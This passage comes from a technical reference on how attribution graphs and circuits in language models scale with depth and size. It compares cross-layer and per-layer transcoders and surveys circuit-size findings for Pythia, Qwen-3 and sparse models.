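The last step of each path leads to the output, so the average path passes through 1.3 features in the CLT graph and 2.7 in the PLT graph.

Path length can explain why the two replacement scores are far apart even though the completeness scores are almost equal. Completeness is roughly the chance that one step backwards through the graph avoids an error node, and the replacement score is roughly the chance that every step back to the prompt does. With a chance of 0.80 per step and 2.3 steps, the replacement score should be about 0.80^2.3 = 0.60, and the reported score is 0.61. With 0.78 per step and 3.7 steps, it should be about 0.40, and the reported score is 0.37.

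The match is surprisingly good, given that this report's calculation takes its path lengths from one prompt and its scores from another, but it should be treated with caution. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The same rule would imply paths of more than four steps in those models, although with scores this close to 1, a little rounding changes the answer a lot.

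If the rule is even roughly right, longer paths lower the replacement scores of deep models. Suppose a model twice as deep as 18L had PLT paths twice as long, with the same completeness. Its replacement score would fall to about 0.16 (calculated here). The graph would trace much less of the output back to the prompt, even if every layer's transcoder were as good as before.

Pruning also has to keep more when paths are longer. The PLT graph's paths are 1.6 times as long, so pruning it at the same threshold has to retain roughly 1.6 times as much influence.

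Single prompts are weak evidence. Ameisen and colleagues say they link to graphs with especially high or low scores, so the 2.3 and 3.7 may exaggerate the typical gap. They also averaged these measures over 260 short passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, but show the averages only in charts. They report that switching from PLTs to a CLT improved the scores more than any other change of method. Lindsey and colleagues also found CLTs better on GPT-2, at a given number of active features, but described the PLTs as "not dramatically worse".

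These comparisons can't show how path length changes with depth, because both dictionaries belong to the same model. Nobody seems to have published average path lengths for models of different depths.

### Seven Copenhagens in a row

Ameisen and colleagues attribute the shorter CLT paths mainly to *amplification*, in which similar features activate one another in layer after layer. Their example is the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose answer is "Denmark". One path in the PLT graph is a chain of seven features that all represent Copenhagen, and this chain collapses into features at layer 1 in the CLT graph.

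With per-layer transcoders (PLTs), every layer whose MLP writes "Copenhagen" to the residual stream needs its own Copenhagen feature, while a single cross-layer feature can cover all of those layers.

A model may write the same thing many times because its residual stream grows with depth. Ameisen and colleagues cite Heimersheim and Turner, who found that the length of this vector grows exponentially from layer to layer in the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models. They conjectured that this growth lets a layer make room for new information without erasing the old. The layer writes the new information at a larger scale, and the normalisation step then shrinks the old part.

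A model has to keep amplifying old information that it still uses. At a hypothetical growth rate of 10% per layer, a vector written once would have about a fifth of its original weight after 17 layers and about a twenty-fifth after 34. Ameisen and colleagues observed the same kind of growth in 18L.

A deeper model could therefore need longer amplification chains, which would give its PLT graphs more nodes without any new concepts. This depends on how fast the residual stream grows per layer. If a deeper model spreads the same total growth over more layers, it may not need more amplification than a shallow one.

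Collapsing the chains makes the graph easier to read, because the reader no longer has to work out that seven nodes mean the same thing. It also makes tracing more robust. If the dictionary lacks a Copenhagen feature at just one layer, the PLT chain breaks, and the researcher can't follow it any further back.

### Steps that a cross-layer transcoder can hide

Some of the steps that the CLT graph collapses may be real steps in the original model. In the PLT graph for the Copenhagen prompt, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and features for the city and the country then reinforce each other over later layers. The CLT graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does the same thing, the CLT graph misrepresents it.

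*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an ICML 2026 paper, argues that CLT training encourages this kind of mistake. A LessWrong post with the same title describes the experiments in detail.

The team first built a tiny network by hand, so that they knew exactly how it worked. It takes four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each +1 or −1, and checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Its first layer tests the two pairs separately, and the single neuron in its second layer combines the results.

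They then trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity, it had no active features at the second layer. Eight features at the first layer worked as a lookup table. Four of them detected the four inputs whose answer is "true" and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. An attribution graph from the CLT would therefore show one step instead of the network's two. A PLT trained on the same network did find the second step.

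The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. It depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined together, which grows only with the square root of their number. For example, if the penalty's other constants are set so that a feature with one decoder vector of length 1 has a penalty of tanh(1) = 0.76, four such features have a total penalty of 3.05. A single feature with four such vectors has a joint length of 2 and a penalty of tanh(2) = 0.96, less than a third as much (calculated here). So training favours features that activate early and write to many layers, whether or not the model works that way.

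It would be a stretch to assume that large models behave like a network with 16 inputs, and the team acknowledges this. A lookup table is easy to build for 16 cases and may be impossible for a realistic range of text. They also looked for signs of the same problem in real models:

- On GPT-2 small, they trained a CLT and PLTs with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 active per layer. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones. The PLTs had similar numbers throughout.
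- On Gemma-2 2B, Kat Dearstyne and Kamal Maher measured how much the features at each layer contributed to the top output, using 60 prompts (45 according to the chart's caption). With PLTs, the running total rose steadily through the model. With a CLT, nearly all of it came from the first two of the 26 layers.

The GPT-2 result may not generalize. When Lindsey and colleagues trained CLTs, they saw the opposite pattern, with the number of active features increasing through most of the model.

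The most concrete example is the MIT software licence, which Gemma-2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The PLT graph includes features for lists of present-tense verbs. The team found no counterpart in the CLT graph, which makes the prediction look like pure memorisation. The verb-list features seem to affect the prediction, since reversing them made the model output "selling" instead of "sell". They also fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts.

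This shows that the CLT missed something, but a commenter on the post pointed out that one missing group of features doesn't establish a general bias. The PLT graph may be wrong too. The team concedes that the model might use a shallow lookup, in which case the intermediate steps would be artifacts of the PLTs. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread discusses toy examples, built around a one-layer model that computes absolute values, in which transcoders work differently from the model they imitate.

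One fix the post suggests is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, and the number would grow in proportion to depth rather than to its square. The team considers penalizing each decoder vector separately the most promising fix, but a commenter who had tried something similar on Qwen-3 saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers.

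A PLT graph may have too many nodes because it repeats features, while a CLT graph may have too few because it skips steps. The gap between the two counts could widen with depth, since a deeper model has room for more repetition and more intermediate steps. Lindsey and colleagues list as an open question what cross-layer connections correspond to in the underlying model.

### Errors that build up over layers

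Depth also makes the graph harder to trust. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the original 18-layer model and its local replacement model, the mismatch between the effects compounded over later layers.

The direction of the effects became less accurate only gradually, but their size could be very inaccurate, and larger dictionaries made the size errors worse. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause. In the original model, a change that makes the residual stream longer also makes the normalisation step divide by a larger number, which limits the effect of the change, but the local replacement model keeps dividing by the old number.

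PLTs did not do clearly better or worse than the CLT. Their directions were about as accurate. Their squared error was lower one layer after the change, but in the largest PLTs it then grew slightly faster. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the CLT may benefit from its shorter paths. If CLTs left out many important steps, one might expect them to do much worse than PLTs on this test, but they did not. However, the test measures general agreement between two models and could miss a single skipped step.

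The graphs predict the effects of interventions reasonably well over short distances. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off one feature at a time, holding the change in place over about three layers, and recorded how later features responded. The rank correlation between these responses and the influence in the graph was 0.72. They found that the graphs predicted effects many layers downstream much less well. A 40-layer model has more room for such long-range effects than 18L, so even an exact node count would be a less reliable guide to how it works.

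### How to separate depth from width

Larger models usually have both more layers and wider ones, with longer vectors and more neurons. A comparison of a small model with a large one can't tell these apart. The Qwen-3 family offers a way around this, as the layer counts in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) show:

| Model | Layers | Open PLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 28 | yes |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 28 | yes |
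| Qwen-3 4B | 36 | yes |
| Qwen-3 8B | 36 | yes |
| Qwen-3 14B | 40 | yes |
| Qwen-3 32B | 64 | no |

The 0.6B and 1.7B models have the same depth, and so do the 4B and 8B models. The open PLTs all have the same number of features per layer, so the total dictionary size is also equal within each pair. If the 8B model has a larger graph than the 4B model on the same prompt, depth can't be the reason.

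A larger model appears to produce a larger graph even at the same depth. If the layers that Shabalin and Piotrowski measured are typical, the 8B model's graph has 26% more feature nodes and room for 58% more edges (calculated here), although the model has no extra layers. Differences between the two sets of transcoders could explain some of this increase.

Judging by the "lowl0" labels mentioned earlier, each pair seems to have matching sparsity settings. Comparing the pairs with each other is harder because the label changes along with the depth. The 4B model has 29% more layers than the 1.7B model and an estimated 2.4 times as many active features.

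The 1.7B and 14B models do share the label. The number of possible edges grows an estimated 18-fold between them. By a rough calculation made here, the increase from 28 to 40 layers would account for a factor of two and denser layers for a factor of nearly nine, so depth would contribute much less to the growth than whatever makes each layer denser.

A proper test would count the active features at every layer and token position, on the same prompts, for all five models. This should take little compute, because the library from Hanna and colleagues can record feature activations without computing any edges. The number of possible edges can then be calculated from the counts. Whoever ran the test would also need to report each transcoder's reconstruction error, and ideally compare transcoders with equal errors, because a sparser but less accurate transcoder could make a model look simpler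 than it is.

Measuring pruned graphs would take more work because it requires lifting the 7,500-feature cap that Hanna and Ameisen used. It should still be feasible for short prompts, since the 14B model's full edge table for the therapist prompt would take only about 7 gigabytes, as estimated earlier.

Nobody appears to have published uncapped node or edge counts for any Qwen-3 model. The equal-depth pairs can show how much graphs grow without extra layers, but isolating the effect of depth would take models of equal width and different depth, with transcoders trained to the same accuracy. Qwen-3 32B, which has 64 layers, would extend the range of depths considerably, but Hanna and colleagues' transcoders only go up to the 14B model.

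## Whether other measures of circuit size grow with model size

All the sizes so far come from graphs built on trained dictionaries, so any growth with model size, including the rise in planning features across the Qwen-3 family, could be due to the model or to its dictionary. One way to separate the two is to leave out the transcoders and measure how many of the model's own components a task requires.

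Researchers call such a set of parts a *circuit*. To find one, they usually rank the model's parts or connections by importance, keep the top ones, disable the rest, and check that the model still behaves as before. The circuit's size depends on what they count as a part and how much of the original behaviour they require it to preserve, so none of the sizes below can be compared directly with the size of an attribution graph.

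### More heads doing the same job

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance on each task. They studied models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open models that share one design and one set of training data. Each node was a whole attention head or MLP, and each edge carried the output of one component to the input of another.

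| Task | Example | Correlation of node count with model size |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", then a number above 32 | 0.9 |
| Indirect object | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", then "Mary" | 0.72 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet", then "are" | 0.72 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't", then "he" | 0.6 |

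All four correlations are positive, but each is based on only the six Pythia sizes in this range. With six data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level (calculated here), and only the one for the greater-than task does. The node counts are also averages over all of training, including early stages when the models couldn't yet do the tasks and the circuits meant little.

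The smallest model also has fewer components that a circuit could include. It has 6 layers, each with 8 heads and one MLP, for a total of 54 components, while the 2.8-billion-parameter model has 1,056.

Tigges and colleagues think the circuits are larger because more heads take on the same roles. On the indirect-object task, models with 160 million or more parameters used broadly the same algorithm. As with amplification chains, a circuit can gain nodes without gaining steps in its algorithm.

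These counts are weak evidence of how many features a larger model would have in an attribution graph. Each MLP is one node here, whether ten or a thousand of its neurons matter. The other nodes are attention heads, which attribution graphs usually don't include.

Some circuits don't seem to grow. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) counted the attention heads responsible for *induction*, or continuing a repeated pattern (after "A B … A", the model predicts "B"). It found 3 to 6 in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, 11 in Pythia 410M, and 3 each in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B. The count of 11 may be the highest because it came from a screen of every head in the model. There is no sign of growth over this eightfold range of parameters.

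### A smaller share can be a larger number

A circuit can make up a smaller share of a larger model's edges and still contain more edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports the size of circuits in Pythia models as a share of all the edges in the model's graph. The last column below, calculated for this report, converts these shares into relative edge counts. It assumes that the nodes are heads and MLPs and that the number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of nodes.

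| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Share of edges in the circuit | Edges relative to Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 6 | 8 | 30.9% | 1 |
| Pythia-410m | 24 | 16 | 4.4% | 8 |
| Pythia-1b | 16 | 8 | 9.1% | 2 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 24 | 16 | 2.8% | 5 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the share falls elevenfold while the number of edges rises about fivefold. If each layer's attention counted as one node instead of 8 or 16, the number of edges would still rise, but only about 1.4-fold.

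Pythia-1b has more parameters than Pythia-410m but fewer layers and heads, so its graph is smaller and a circuit of a given size takes up more of it. This makes Pythia-1b look like an exception to the trend of circuits taking up a smaller share of the graph as models grow.

The most useful comparison is between Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b. They have the same number of layers and heads, so their graphs are the same size and the conversion doesn't affect the comparison. The 1.4b model differs only in using longer vectors, and its circuits have about a third fewer edges. If the two sets of circuits are equally faithful, this suggests that a larger model can need a smaller circuit when depth stays the same.

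*Circuit Condensation* (2026) also found no consistent growth. It retrains a model to concentrate one behaviour in as few edges (connections between attention heads) as possible, then counts the edges that remain. In three Qwen-3 models of increasing size, the circuit for subject-verb agreement shrank from 1,054 edges to 205 and then 190, and the one for induction from 404 to 228 and then 88. Two other tasks showed no such trend in Qwen-3. In Llama, the agreement circuit grew from 263 edges in the 1B model to 314 in the 3B model.

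Accuracy on the agreement task ranged from 0.71 to 0.84, so differences in performance may account for some of the differences in size. Because of the retraining, the reported sizes measure how far a circuit can be compressed, which isn't necessarily how large it was in the original model.

Some Qwen-3 circuits shrink with model size even though the estimated number of active transcoder features grows substantially. This can happen because the feature count includes every feature that activates on a prompt, relevant or not, while a circuit includes only what one task needs. A larger model could therefore have a larger raw graph and a smaller circuit.

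### How much of the model one prediction needs

In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a model is needed to reproduce its full set of next-token probabilities on ordinary text, rather than on a chosen task.

The nodes are states of the residual stream, two per layer at each token position, one after attention and one after the MLP. The edges are the operations that build each state: what one head copies from one position to another, what the MLP adds, and the residual connection that carries the previous state forward. For a model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and a 100-token input, the graph has 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges, over 99% of which are attention edges.

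This total is about as large as some raw attribution graphs, but it grows differently with depth. Doubling the depth to 64 layers only doubles the count, to 10.2 million edges (calculated here with the same formula), because each edge leads only to the next state. If layer 2 affects layer 20, the effect travels along a chain of residual connections, whereas an attribution graph would represent it with a single edge.

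To find a small subgraph that does most of the work, they use a method called *s-Trace*:

1. Score each edge by the size of the vector it carries, relative to everything else entering the same node.
2. Start from the last token's final state and repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge that leads into the part already selected.
3. Stop when the subgraph reaches a chosen size.
4. Run the model with all the other edges set to zero and compare its probabilities with the original ones.

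They did this for ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using several thousand Wikipedia passages and 26 subgraph sizes. The results fall into two phases:

- **Construction**, from about 0.01% to 1% of the edges. The error drops steeply. At around 0.1%, which they call the minimal core, the subgraph already recovers the most likely next token, mostly using edges in early layers. By 1%, it recovers the top 40% to 60% of the probability.
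- **Refinement**, above 1%. Each added edge helps only a little. More of the new edges come from later layers and from attention.

In the 100-token example, the minimal core would have about 5,000 edges, and the construction phase would end at about 50,000 edges (calculated here). These are upper limits because the method ranks edges by magnitude, not by tested effect, and a better ranking might find smaller subgraphs.

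Kervadec and colleagues conclude that density is "largely independent of architecture or parameter scale". They base this on the finding that passages needing many edges in one model tend to need many in the others, with an average correlation of 0.52. This correlation doesn't show that a 14B model uses the same share of its edges as a 7B model, and a twofold range of sizes is too narrow to show much about growth.

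However, the phases occur at similar shares in all ten models, and a constant share would mean more edges in a larger model. If the minimal core is 0.1% of the edges in both Qwen-3 8B and Qwen-3 14B, it has about 39% more edges in the 14B model, which has 40 layers of 40 heads instead of 36 layers of 32 (calculated here).

### Circuits made of neurons

Of these, the circuits that Arora and colleagues traced on MLP neurons are the most similar to attribution graphs. Each node is one neuron at one token position, and each edge is a direct effect between two neurons, with attention patterns and normalisation frozen.

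In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's choice between singular and plural verbs almost perfectly. Edges were much more numerous. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, which allow up to 500,000 edges, they needed about 100,000 edges to preserve over 80% of the model's preference for the right verb. (They describe this as 10% of the candidate edges, but it is 20% of the maximum they give.)

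That is more than the tens of thousands of edges in a typical pruned attribution graph, even though the task is a very simple piece of grammar. But the standards differ, because pruning an attribution graph doesn't require the model to still work without the discarded edges.

They also traced the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found 257 neurons. This falls between the two feature counts for Gemma-2 2B on a similar prompt, 203 and 1,182, but the agreement means very little. The neuron count includes every neuron that contributes at least 0.5% of the combined score of the model's top five answers. A larger model that spread the same work over more neurons could therefore have fewer above this fixed threshold.

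The choice of unit affects circuit size even without a dictionary. When Arora and colleagues used the entries of each MLP's output vector as nodes instead of the neurons inside the MLP, circuits in the same model became about 100 times larger. But when they built circuits from sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2 2B, increasing the dictionary size from 16,000 to 65,000 features made no significant difference to circuit size. This fits the earlier finding that a larger dictionary doesn't necessarily produce a larger graph.

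The agreement experiment showed the same overall pattern when repeated on Gemma-2 2B and 9B. The repeat was meant to check that neurons work well as units in other models, and it didn't test whether the 9B model needs more of them than the 2B model.

### Larger models with smaller circuits

The best evidence that circuits don't have to grow with model size comes from models designed to be easy to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

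Here a node is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one entry of the residual stream. An edge is one non-zero weight. For each of 20 simple coding tasks, the researchers pruned the model to the smallest circuit that still did the task well, then averaged the number of edges across tasks. The circuit for closing a string with the right type of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

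Those 9 edges aren't comparable to 9 edges in an attribution graph. Here a neuron counts once, no matter how many tokens it is active on, and each edge is a single weight, whereas an edge in an attribution graph can combine a huge number of weights.

Circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well. General ability, as measured by code prediction, therefore does not determine circuit size on its own.

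Gao and colleagues then made the sparse models wider without adding layers. The wider models had smaller circuits than narrower models of equal ability. When the number of non-zero weights was also kept fixed, the wider models were better at predicting code and easier to trace. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the outcome as "increasingly capable models with increasingly simple circuits".

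If the number of non-zero weights is fixed, a wider model has fewer connections per neuron. When Gao and colleagues allowed more non-zero weights at a given width, the models became more capable but their circuits grew. Training on more code generally had the same effect. Ordinary language models get larger by adding connections as well as neurons, so they may not follow the trend seen with a fixed number of non-zero weights.

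The models in these experiments are also much smaller than those elsewhere in this reference. Keeping circuits simple beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains unsolved, and Gao and colleagues expect that complex behaviour in more capable models would produce "extremely large and complicated circuits" even if the method scales well.

They also don't test depth, since the number of layers stayed constant. However, one of their circuits suggests what extra layers might do. In a model that counts nested brackets, one attention layer writes the nesting depth to the residual stream, and the next layer appears to amplify it. The researchers simplified the circuit by removing the second layer's contribution and scaling up the first layer's to compensate. The circuit didn't involve a transcoder, so at least some of the repetition in attribution graphs could come from the model itself.
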